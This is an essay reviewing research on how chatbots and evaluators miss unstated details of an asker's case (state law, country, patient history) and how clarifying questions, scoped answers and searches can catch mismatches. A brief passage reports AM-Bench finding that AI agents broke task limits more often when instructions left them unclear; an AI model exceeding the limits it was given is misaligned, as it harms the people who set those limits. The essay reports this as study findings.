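In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that medical fact-checking should be a conversation, because most people who ask a chatbot a question don't include their medical record. They asked five clinical experts to check health claims from Reddit against clinical trial abstracts. The experts disagreed about what the claims meant, even though they saw the full posts.

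In one post, a person with ADHD wrote that their medication seemed to stop working in the last ten days of each menstrual cycle. They had read that herbs were "proven to be helping with regulating the cycle" and asked whether the herbs might help with ADHD. Some experts thought "regulating" meant relieving menstrual symptoms, and others that it meant skipping periods. The experts also doubted that the cycle affected the medication at all.

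A claim-by-claim checker might rewrite this as "Certain herbs relieve menstrual symptoms" and find a trial that supports it. Joseph and colleagues object that such rewriting separates a claim from what the patient wanted, which here was for the medication to work all month. A verdict of "true" wouldn't help with that, and it could reinforce a mistaken premise. They propose, but don't build or test, a system that asks what the patient means, looks for evidence on that question and says so when none exists.

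In the final round, all five experts judged the same five claims, and their agreement on the verdict was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.12). In 20 of the 25 judgments, the expert found no relevant trials, and for three of the claims all five experts chose that label. The kappa is therefore weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because when one label is that common, chance agreement is already high and kappa can be low even if people often agree. The experts' interpretations of the posts are better evidence for the argument.

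The best defense of claim-level scores is that they do a narrower job well. Splitting answers into claims is accurate. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers examined 410 claims and found that 409 were faithful to the original answer and 397 made sense on their own. *VetScore* reports problems in 11 of 120 segments, but correcting them changed the scores by only 0.006 on average. The method is also cheap. Huang and colleagues paid about $150 for GPT-5.4 to label 27,751 claims from 540 answers, or about 28 cents per answer. Joseph and colleagues accept that conversations would be slower and harder to scale, but think they are worth it.

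Scoring each claim also identifies the wrong sentence, which a general verdict on the answer doesn't do. Facts still need to be checked in a conversation, because a system that asks good questions can give a false answer.

This reply is convincing if people treat the score as the share of claims that have support, but not if they take 100% to mean that the advice suits the asker. The two approaches can also work together. A checker can ask the woman with the headache whether she is pregnant, then test a claim that includes her answer.

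## What evaluators miss when they do not know the case

A checker could have asked the woman with the headache whether she was pregnant, but it would have needed a reason to ask. Suppose someone in Los Angeles asks a chatbot, "Can I record a phone call without telling the other person?" The chatbot says they can, as long as they take part in the call. Federal law and most states, including New York, allow this, but California makes it a crime to record a confidential call without everyone's consent.

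### Three kinds of missing knowledge

An evaluator who passes this reply may lack any of three things:

| What the evaluator may not know | In this example | Can a web search supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The details of the case | The asker is in California | No, unless the question includes them |
| That a detail matters | The rule depends on the state | Often, if the evaluator searches for exceptions |
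| What the rule would be otherwise | California requires everyone's consent | Yes, once the evaluator thinks of California |

California's rule takes seconds to find, but nothing in the question or the reply suggests looking for it.

A privacy lawyer who knows that states differ on consent would notice, without searching, that a question about it doesn't name the state. The lawyer has two answers in mind and can't choose between them without that information. A pediatrician would likewise notice that a question about a child's dose leaves out the child's weight. Someone who knows only one rule, or none, would see an ordinary question with a clear answer.

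This kind of expertise depends on knowing the alternatives. British judges can spot foreign law because it differs from the law they know. But a lawyer who had worked only in New York might accept the reply about phone calls, since it matches New York's rule.

It is less clear how much better specialists do in practice, because studies that compare them with other evaluators tend to count all errors together. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, at least one physician flagged 16 of 100 ChatGPT answers as potentially harmful, but patients rated those answers just as useful as the others. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators looked for factual errors in 70 chatbot answers about medicines. The expert found errors in 56% of the answers, the beginner in 46%, and the intermediate evaluator in 33%. Neither result separates false answers from answers that didn't fit the patient,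 so the specialist's advantage in noticing a missing age or state is still an inference.

### What askers leave out

Askers usually know their own case, but they may not know which details to mention.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LexPilot* with 16 undergraduates in China, half of them law students. Each student read about a real civil case for two minutes, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the person suing. Legal experts had picked out two details in each case that decided the outcome. The law students included 86.6% of these details, while the other students included 68.1% in messages that were almost as long. Both groups had read the same facts, so the difference probably comes from knowing what matters, though law students may also find legal facts easier to remember.

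The researchers then gave the incomplete messages to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Only 4% to 7% of the replies mentioned that information was missing. Another 27% to 35% explained how the answer depended on the missing detail, which is also reasonable. The rest, about 60% to 68%, predicted the court's decision or gave general advice that ignored the gap.

In one case, a farmer and a neighbor had signed a document after the police settled a dispute over a sheep. The neighbor later took 500 bundles of the farmer's cornstalks. Kimi-K2.5 told the farmer to sue without asking what the document said. If the document gave the neighbor the cornstalks, the claim could fail. An evaluator who only looked up whether people can sue over stolen crops would find that they can, and might miss this problem.

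*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on medical questions. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of patients with common conditions and asked what was wrong and what kind of care the patient needed. Participants consulted one of three chatbots or used their usual sources. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

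| Model | Given the full description | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues suggest that the models did worse in conversation because participants hadn't passed on necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations they read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Results got even worse because participants didn't use what the chatbot had told them. Fewer than 34.5% of those with a chatbot named a relevant condition in their final answer, a lower share than in the group without one.

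Two participants described the same emergency, bleeding around the brain, to GPT-4o. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, one wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told them to get urgent care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the chatbot suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. Nobody knows exactly why the replies differed, but a sudden, extremely severe headache is a well-known warning sign, and the second description doesn't say how suddenly it came on. Rest would suit many people with migraines, so an evaluator who saw only the second participant's message could easily find support for the chatbot's advice.

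The chatbots also made assumptions about where people lived. In one conversation, a chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and told them to call Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number.

These conversations took place between August and October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. But the people left out the details, and a more knowledgeable model doesn't change what people think to mention. Evaluators who test chatbots on simulated users may also underestimate the problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a model playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

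Some evidence suggests that people do know what to mention. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, showed people in the US a list of 14 personal details, such as income and debt, and asked which they would include when seeking advice. Professionals ranked the same details by how much they mattered for safe advice. On health topics, the top fives in the two rankings shared 4.5 details on average, while two random sets of five would share about 1.8. On finance the overlap was 3.75. But choosing from a list is easier than thinking of a detail unprompted, and no general list would include the document that the farmer signed.

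### Giving evaluators the missing context

If evaluators go wrong because they can't see the case, seeing it should change their verdicts. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contextualized Evaluations* with 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to compare language models. Three models each judged whether a query needed more context, and all three agreed that 1,881 did, just over half.

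The researchers used models to write follow-up questions and possible answers for each of these queries. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might ask whether the person has high blood pressure. They then compared three pairs of models in three settings:

- **No context.** Neither the models nor the evaluators see the follow-up answers.
- **Evaluator only.** The models answer the bare query, but the evaluators see the follow-up answers.
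- **Both.** The models and the evaluators both see them.

People provided 2,700 ratings, from three raters on each of 100 queries for every pair and setting. Other language models judged all 1,881 queries.

Agreement was measured as the average share of raters who chose the most popular verdict. With context, it rose by about 3 to 11 percentage points among the model judges. Among people, it rose by 3 to 5 points in five of the six comparisons and by 9 in the other, the only statistically significant rise. This measure can look high even when raters guess. Three people who picked at random between two responses would score 75%, or 63% if they also chose "tie" a third of the time. The human raters scored 66% to 71% without context and 71% to 76% with it, so their agreement was weak either way.

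Context had a larger effect on which model won. The table shows the first model's lead over the second, in percentage points. A negative number means the second model won more often.

| Pair and judges | No context | Evaluator only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, people | −9 | −10 | +20 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, models | −14 | +8 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, people | +21 | +9 | +31 |
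| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, models | 0 | −10 | +51 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large, people | −15 | −13 | +15 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large, models | +16 | −6 | +28 |

The middle column is the best test of what evaluators miss, because only the evaluators were given the context. The model judges reversed their preference on two of the three pairs and moved from a near tie to a clear preference on the third. People kept the same favorite in all three. The human rankings changed only when the answering models also saw the context and could write different answers. So the experiment gives good evidence that context affects model judges, but only weak evidence that it changes which model people prefer.

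Many of the follow-up questions were also about the answer's length or style rather than facts about the asker. A rater who learned that the asker wanted a short summary might change a verdict for reasons unrelated to whether the answer's facts fit the case.

The models in that experiment date from 2024, but later work suggests the same. Kempermann and colleagues collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had another model, o3, rate how safe it was. Without information about the user, o3 rated the advice 5 out of 7 on average. With information showing that the user was highly vulnerable, for instance through debt, illness and isolation together, it rated the same advice 3. For users with few such problems, it gave a 5 or 6. Adding up to five personal details to the user's question raised the score for the most vulnerable users to nearly 4, still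 about a point lower than when o3 had no information about them. The researchers didn't compare o3's ratings with those of human experts, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

A model judge may fail to use the details of a case even when it is shown them. *PersEvalBench (2026)* includes responses that fail to account for relevant information about the user. With the full context, two human annotators each recognized 94.4% of these errors, and the best reported model judge recognized 63.9%, though the comparison covers only 36 errors. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that the judges could learn from new information but were unlikely to change a verdict when the context contradicted their prior assumptions.

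### Who the default answer is for

An answer to an underspecified question has to assume something about the asker, so it fits some people better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's default answers were to different kinds of users. The answers seemed to suit people from Western cultures, people with higher incomes, and young or middle-aged adults best. Human ratings of a small sample agreed moderately with Gemini's on age and culture (correlations of 0.65 and 0.53) but only weakly on income (0.28). The researchers call the pattern a potential bias that needs stronger evidence.

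In a later study, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about matters such as unemployment insurance and discrimination law, none of which named a country. They wrote each prompt in both English and Chinese, and a bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each response assumed.

With no extra instructions, about 24% of the English responses assumed American rules. Most of the others compared several countries or stayed general. When the researchers told the models to give only one answer, the American share rose to 74.5%. The Chinese-made models gave American rules more often than the American-made ones (81% against 70%). With the same instruction, 53.3% of the responses in Chinese assumed China's rules, which would mislead someone in Toronto who prefers to write in Chinese.

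The prompts were short phrases rather than full questions from real users, so these percentages may not hold for ordinary conversations. But the models often avoided choosing a country until they were told to give a single answer, and evaluators who prefer short, direct replies could create similar pressure.

### What this could do to training

Developers often train models on evaluators' verdicts, so anything evaluators consistently miss can affect how a model behaves. Suppose 100 people ask whether they can record a call, and 70 live where one person's consent is enough. An evaluator checks the facts in each final answer but never learns where anyone lives.

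| What the model does | Answers that pass the fact check | People who get the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" to everyone | 100 | 70 |
| Asks for the state, then answers | 100 | 100 |

If the reward depends only on the facts, both ways of answering score the same even though one misleads 30 people, so the model has no incentive to ask. If the evaluator rates only the first reply, a question may even score lower than "yes" because it contains no answer to check.

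This is an inference about how such rewards would work. To test it directly, researchers could train two models, one on verdicts from evaluators who saw the case and one on verdicts from evaluators who didn't, then count the facts in each model's answers that don't fit the case.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, came fairly close to such a test. They suspected that models rarely ask for clarification because annotators judge only the next reply, and so prefer complete answers to questions even when those answers presume too much. They trained three small models using simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, who answered the model's clarifying question. The training labels depended on whether the model's final answer was the one each user wanted. Compared with standard labels, this improved the models'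 F1 score, which measures how well their answers matched the intended ones, by 4% to 5%. The questions were ambiguous factual searches, so the size of the gain may not carry over to medicine or law.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) examined a widely used set of synthetic preference data. The assistant asked a question in 13.8% of the preferred examples, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. As the researchers trained a small model on this data, its choices about when to seek clarification agreed less and less with those of human supporters in conversations about emotional problems. That fits the idea that preference data can discourage questions, but it doesn't show that the rejected questions were useful, and some were probably rejected for good reason.

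Ordinary users have the same difficulty when they rate an answer. The person in Los Angeles will probably be satisfied with "yes" and give it a thumbs up.

### When asking back is worth the cost

A default answer is often right for most people who ask. If it is right for 95 out of 100 people, questioning all of them first wastes a lot of time. Under OpenAI's guidelines for its models, which *SpecEval (2025)* reproduces, an assistant should usually attempt an answer and mention what further information would help. The exceptions are requests that are unclear or too hard to complete without more information, and cases where the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious.

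*Act or Clarify? (2026)* proposes that people decide whether to ask by *expected regret*, which is how much worse they expect their best guess to turn out than an answer based on full information. In a simple version, let *m* be the share of askers whom the default answer doesn't fit, *L* the average harm a wrong answer does to each of them, and *c* the cost of answering one question. If the question always leads to the right answer, it is worth asking when

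m × L > c.

The invented numbers below compare the phone call with a question about how long to boil an egg. Eggs take longer at high altitude, so the usual answer is wrong for some people there. All losses are in minutes of the asker's time.

| For 100 askers | Recording a call | Boiling an egg |
|---|---|---|
| People the default doesn't fit | 30 | 5 |
| Harm to each of them | 200 | 2 |
| Total harm without a question | 6,000 | 10 |
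| Total cost of a half-minute question | 50 | 50 |
| Worth asking? | Yes | No |

For the phone call, the question is worth asking if the default is wrong for more than 0.25% of askers (0.5 ÷ 200), while for the egg the threshold is 25% (0.5 ÷ 2). The harm from a wrong answer can therefore matter more than how often the default is wrong, so even a default that is right for 99% of people may not be good enough.

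Asking a question can take up more time than people spend answering it. If five of the 100 people give up when the chatbot asks them something, and each loses 20 minutes as a result, the total time lost rises from 50 to 150 minutes, which is still small compared with 6,000. A question also saves less time if people can't answer it. Suppose a standard dose is wrong for two patients in 100 because of their kidneys, and the harm to each is equivalent to losing 500 minutes. Asking everyone about kidney function would save 1,000 minutes if both patients knew the answer, but only 100 on average if one such patient in ten knows. That is twice the 50 minutes spent answering, but less than the 150 minutes lost if five people also give up.

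Asking about everything is rarely sensible. The queries in *Contextualized Evaluations* had about nine follow-up questions each. At half a minute per question, answering them all would take 100 people a total of 450 minutes. Each question has to be worth the time it takes, and the first one or two will often provide most of the benefit. Models also have difficulty judging when to ask. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask more questions, it asked about 50% more follow-up questions than human supporters did, but its timing improved little. *LexPilot* later tested ten models on recognizing whether a legal query was complete, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.72 out of 1.

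The total also doesn't show who is harmed. A default that assumes a healthy American adult will repeatedly fail the same people, such as recent immigrants and patients with several illnesses. Wang and Suresh point out that frequent questions can also burden newcomers, who may not know the official terms needed to answer them. That is a reason to ask plain questions, such as "Which state are you in?"

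An evaluator can make this calculation without knowing where the asker lives, using only a rough idea of how many people the default would mislead and how badly it could hurt them. The privacy lawyer could estimate both and mark the chatbot down for not asking, even if the person turned out to live in New York.

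## Checks that can catch a mismatch

A privacy lawyer notices when a question about recording calls doesn't name the state. People without that training need a routine for finding such gaps, and six checks can help.

| Check | What it tests | What the checker must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the case before reading the answer | Whether the question leaves out something that could matter | Which kinds of detail can matter |
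| Have the answer state the scope of each fact | Whether that scope includes the case | The asker's details |
| Search the question with the case's details | Whether sources about this case give the same answer | The details, and that they matter |
| Search for variants ("does this differ by state, age or version?") | Whether a missing detail would change the answer | The topic, and a guess at what might vary |
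| Read the scope section of the source | Whether the source covers the case | The details, and how the source would classify them |
| Run the code in the asker's version | Whether the code works there | The exact version and the correct result |

The search for variants demands the least knowledge, so it suits outsiders best.

### Writing down the case first

Before reading the answer, an evaluator can write five headings (place, person, units, date and version) and fill in whatever the question supplies. A blank heading is a reason to ask or search. Doing this first matters because an answer can make its own assumptions look natural. For example, an evaluator who has already read "21 days" is probably less likely to wonder which state the tenant lives in.

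"Person" is the hardest heading to complete. *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning* (2025) includes a prompt that lists details a health question may leave out, such as the timing of symptoms, current medicines, pregnancy and access to care. An evaluator who worked through that list would have considered pregnancy before approving ibuprofen for the woman with the headache.

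A checklist works better if the checker has to fill it in. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, tested AI agents on questions about Indian mutual funds. In one, an investor asks how much they will receive for selling units that have gained 52,835 rupees. The investor lives abroad, so India withholds 30% of the gain plus a 4% levy on that tax, or roughly 16,500 rupees. An answer that assumes the investor lives in India overstates the payment by that amount. Across two such questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the deciding fact in 1 of 10 runs when a tool's description mentioned it, and in all 10 when a tool or checklist required it.

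A model can also find a detail and then fail to use it. In another 15 runs, the same model found that the investor lived abroad, but in 14 it repeated a figure that another tool had calculated for residents. The researchers chose this model because it had failed in earlier trials. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash found the facts and used them correctly in all 20 of their runs.

### Having the answer state its scope

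Over the three years to September 2026, one Indian fund returned 14.72% a year in its Direct plan and 13.97% in its Regular plan, which charges higher fees. If a chatbot says only that the fund returned 14.72% a year, an investor in the Regular plan has no reason to doubt the figure. If it adds "in the Direct plan", the investor can see that the figure doesn't apply to them, even if they hadn't known that returns differ between plans.

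Yadav and colleagues recommend labeling every figure this way, but they didn't test the effect on readers. They did test whether an AI judge could catch mislabeled figures. In one answer, a model reported a month's change in the value of a group of funds as the money investors had put in. Investors had actually put in about a third of that amount. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 23 of 44 such errors when it saw the data, and 40 when it also had a description of what each field measured.

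The same judge passed 42 of 52 answers that had chosen one meaning of a vague question without saying so, because each correctly answered the question as worded. To catch these, an evaluator would have to treat failing to state the scope as a fault.

A scope statement can also be false. A chatbot might tell the New York tenant that the 21-day deadline applies "throughout the United States". That error is easier to find than one where the scope is left unstated, because readers can look up where a rule applies.

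### Searching for the case and for variants

Adding the case's details to a search helps only with details the checker has. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit in tests where models rewrote an incomplete health question before answering it. The rewritten question contained no new information about the patient.

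Searching for variants of a fact can show that a question lacks a necessary detail. A search for "Does the deadline for returning a deposit differ by state?" will quickly turn up a second deadline, which is enough to show that the tenant's question was incomplete. The search fails if the checker guesses the wrong kind of detail. A tenant in a rent-stabilized apartment in 2024 would have learned that New York differs from California, but not that the type of apartment also mattered.

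Surveying other states' laws can also turn up false variants. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), a study of tools that do such surveys, found that Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI often cited provisions with similar keywords from unrelated fields, such as discrimination statutes in searches about unemployment insurance. Thorough surveys are also slow, and one tool in the study, STARA, needed about 3.3 hours to answer a single question for all fifty states. An evaluator usually needs only to find one state that differs and ask where the person lives.

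### Reading the source and running the code

Statutes often specify the contracts they cover, as guidelines do for patients and manuals for releases. A reader can check the case directly against that scope, but the limit may be in another document. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* notes that many states implement their unemployment rules through regulations and official guidance, so someone who read only the statute could miss an exception.

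For software, running the code is often faster than reading about it. One line of code would have settled the question about PyTorch 1.10 that several web searches left open. The evaluator has to use the asker's version, because a newer installation is a different case. A successful run doesn't show that the result is right or that the program stayed within every limit. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on 48 computer tasks, found that when instructions left the limits unclear, agents still finished most of the tasks but broke the limits more often.

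### A web search or the right guideline

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, measured how much a search helps when the right advice depends on the country or the date. The study, from Google Research, used BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference with separate US and International editions. The researchers built two sets of patient scenarios:

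- **Region.** In 731 scenarios the two editions give different advice. Each scenario has one set of grading criteria for the US and another for the International edition.
- **Date.** Another 630 scenarios concern US advice that changed between December 2025 and September 2026.

In one of the date scenarios, a 57-year-old man has mildly high blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. The old advice was to give patients with his blood pressure drugs only if their risk was at least 10%, so he would have been told only to change his habits. The new threshold is 7.5%, so he should also start a drug.

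Seven Gemini models wrote a plan for each patient, and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded whether the plan followed the advice for that region or date. The table shows the average percentage of plans that followed it. Bergamaschi and colleagues state the scores of 70.9, 77.0 and 82.4 directly, and the other scores can be calculated from the differences they report.

| What the models had | Updated advice | International cases | US cases |
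|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's details | 70.9 | 58.1 | 69.2 |
| The same plus a web search | 75.5 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
| The same plus the right guideline | 85.9 | 77.0 | 82.4 |

Web search added 4.6 percentage points on updated advice and 4.2 on International cases. Supplying the right guideline added 15.0 and 18.9 points, so search achieved about 31% of that gain on updated advice and 22% on International cases. The models ran only one batch of searches, and an agent that could read the results and search again might do better.

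The International scores are low even though the prompt named the region. The models had to write their answers, whereas in CrossLex they chose between options. The researchers noticed that models might tell a patient to call 999, the British emergency number, while still applying American criteria. A British reader would probably mistake this for local advice.

Models given a guideline from the wrong region, or an outdated one, scored lower than models given no guideline. Even with the right guideline, 23% of International plans fell short of the standard. A full guideline covers many kinds of patient, and the model has to find the part that applies. In a separate test on 3,200 US scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the advice 92.4% of the time with the full guideline and 96.2% of the time with only the relevant section.

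The Google researchers tested only Gemini models from the company's smaller Flash and Flash Lite lines. Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and graded the answers. The grader agreed exactly with physicians on 89% of 200 plans, but the researchers had tuned it on those plans and hadn't validated it on the region and date scenarios. The gains are more trustworthy than the absolute scores because the same grader graded the answers in every setting.

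### Filtering sources by version, place or patient

A search system can also remove out-of-scope sources before the model reads them. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a system that records each document's version and, if a question names a version, searches only the documents for that version. One of the paper's questions is how stable `assert.CallTracker` is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a program for running JavaScript. The manual for version 16.20.2 marks this function as deprecated, while earlier manuals list it as experimental or stable. An ordinary search returns passages from several manuals at once.

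With DeepSeek-R1 70B, the filter raised accuracy from 55% to 100% on 20 questions that named a version. Across all 100 questions in the test, the same model scored 90% with the full system, compared with 58% with an ordinary search. With the much smaller Llama 3 8B, the overall score rose only from 47% to 55%.

A filter by country works only if the system knows which country applies. If the question doesn't name one, the system may guess it from the language. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) consider this unreliable in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. A question in Spanish could come from Madrid, rural Oaxaca or Buenos Aires, and guidelines differ between countries even for common diseases. For example, to decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis, American doctors combine bone density with a risk tool that has about ten variables, while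 the tool in German-speaking countries has more than 50.

Filters also rely on correct labels. *MedGuideX* (2026) tagged medical guidelines by disease, age group, race, gender and date to prepare training material for a model. When several guidelines had the same tags, it kept only the newest. Similar tags could also filter a search. To restrict the collection to American guidelines, *MedGuideX* took documents from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from PubMed. But PubMed, though run by the US government, indexes medical articles from around the world, so a Japanese guideline could enter the collection as American.

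### Models that ask for the missing detail

When the detail is missing, the remaining option is to ask for it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they had to answer the questions, even the model that asked most often sought clarification in only about 5% of its responses. Retrieved passages made the models ask even less, so a search can supply better facts but also make a model less likely to notice what is missing.

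Instructions can help a model catch a mismatch. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt that tells a model to identify missing information that could change the answer, ask focused questions when needed and state its assumptions. All four models tested scored higher with this prompt on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical answers. The prompt also told them to look for mistaken premises, so the instructions about missing information may account for only part of the gain.

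Abbasian and colleagues built a separate program that chooses questions from a database of medical relationships and asks the patient before the chatbot answers. In one test, models judged whether a food was safe for a patient whose health condition the researchers had removed from the question. Of the 487 foods, 186 were unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy without questions | Accuracy with questions | Unsafe foods approved without questions | Unsafe foods approved with questions |
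|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.3% | 91.8% | 42 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.3% | 89.3% | 22 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 90.3% | 5 | 26 |

Accuracy rose for all five models, but Gemini approved more unsafe foods because it became less cautious in general. The models also scored high without asking any questions, which suggests that the food itself was often a strong clue. In a second test, the researchers hid about half of each patient's symptoms. Asking questions raised the rate of exact diagnoses from at most 11% to at least 57% for all five models. In both tests, a simulated patient answered from a complete record, and real patients would know and remember less.

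Even a good question may not lead to the right answer. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) contains 173 questions about company accounts that have more than one correct answer. Meta's operating income for 2023, for example, was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for the division that includes Facebook and Instagram. Five models answered 90% to 95% of the questions correctly when they were told the intended meaning at the start, but the best of them reached 28.9% when they had to find it out by asking. The models usually asked about the right kind of ambiguity but failed to use the reply. The simulated user could only say "yes", "no" or "I don't know", which probably made the task harder than an ordinary conversation.

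### A complete check on one answer

Suppose a woman in Leeds, England, asks a chatbot, "I'm 46 and have type 2 diabetes. Should I take a statin?" Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol. The chatbot says yes, because guidelines recommend a moderate-intensity statin for adults aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. That is the American advice, whatever the patient's calculated risk of heart disease. Its scope has two parts, the kind of patient and the country, and she has stated only the first. An evaluator in the US, who doesn't know where she lives, checks the reply:

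| Step | What the evaluator finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the case | Person: 46, type 2 diabetes. Place: blank | A gap to investigate |
| 2. Look up the recommendation | American guidelines agree | Passes |
| 3. Compare the patient with the guideline's scope | She has type 2 diabetes and is between 40 and 75 | Passes |
| 4. Search "statin type 2 diabetes age 46" | Probably more American pages | Probably passes |
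| 5. Search "statin type 2 diabetes guidelines by country" | British guidance depends on the patient's ten-year risk | Exposes a possible mismatch |
| 6. Ask where she lives | England | Confirms the mismatch |

The recommendation is accurate and she is the right kind of patient, so an evaluator could do steps 2 and 3 perfectly and still approve the reply. The blank left in step 1 prompts the search in step 5.

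The evaluator still has to find the right answer. Bergamaschi and colleagues use British guidance in this example, under which doctors estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and routinely offer a statin if it is 10% or more. Their patient's risk is 4.5%, so the chatbot's "yes" is wrong for her. If her risk were 12%, "yes" would be correct, but it would still rest on another country's rule, like the answer about the size of the New York tenant's deposit.

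An evaluator who can't ask her anything can still mark the reply down for omitting that its advice is American. A better reply would be: "In the US, guidelines recommend one for nearly everyone your age with type 2 diabetes. In the UK, it depends on your ten-year risk." This is accurate in both countries, and she learns what to find out next.

### Details that nobody lists

The woman's risk score was a second missing detail, and it became relevant only once the evaluator knew the country. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied problems that lack several details at once. Models rarely classified a logic puzzle with missing facts as complete. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number of missing facts more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right two facts in more than 40% of these puzzles,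 or exactly the right three in more than 20% of the harder ones. Models often stopped asking before they had enough information to answer.

In the researchers' medical problems, an early finding determines which question should come next. Models were less accurate when they asked in the wrong order, even if they eventually learned everything they needed. For the statin, it makes sense to ask about the country first, because the American advice doesn't depend on the risk score.

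People who use the five headings can also stop too early. The entry "46, type 2 diabetes" under "person" looks complete, but the woman may have stopped taking a statin two years ago because it damaged her muscles. Nothing in her question, the reply or either country's general rule would lead an evaluator to ask about this. A doctor would probably ask about past reactions before prescribing. An open question such as "Is there anything else about your health or medicines that might matter?" gives her a chance to mention it, but only if she sees the connection.

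### Too many questions and less checking afterward

Prompting a model to look for gaps can make it ask many unnecessary questions. Yadav and colleagues had a small model state what the question asked for and what each piece of data measured before it answered. On questions with ambiguous data, wrong answers fell from 38 of 53 to 9, but replies that asked the user a question rose from 1 to 33, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to 0. The model also asked questions in 21 of 53 cases where the data were complete. The researchers estimate that this check is better than both doing nothing and always asking only if an unnecessary question is at least half as bad as a wrong answer and at most about as bad.

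*CLARA* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a system for querying cancer genetics data. The system caught every question whose answer depended on how it was interpreted, but interrupted users unnecessarily on 13 others. A system that checked only the wording interrupted much less often but missed one question whose interpretation mattered. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that asking users more questions didn't keep improving the results, and that users could answer a smaller share of the questions on longer lists.

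In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 8 of 10 participants preferred a health assistant that asked questions for four turns before answering over one that answered immediately.

But questions may also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions. In one scenario, the participant needs a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asks whether they want to install it themselves. A faulty recommendation could match that preference but miss the deadline.

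People who had answered questions felt better understood and spent less time reviewing the recommendations. They also accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. The recommendations matched their stated preferences, so the better fit may explain part of the effect, rather than the questions themselves. They were more likely to accept errors in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered than in the other parts. If the chatbot had asked the woman in Leeds where she lived and then given her American advice anyway, she might have been even less likely to notice.
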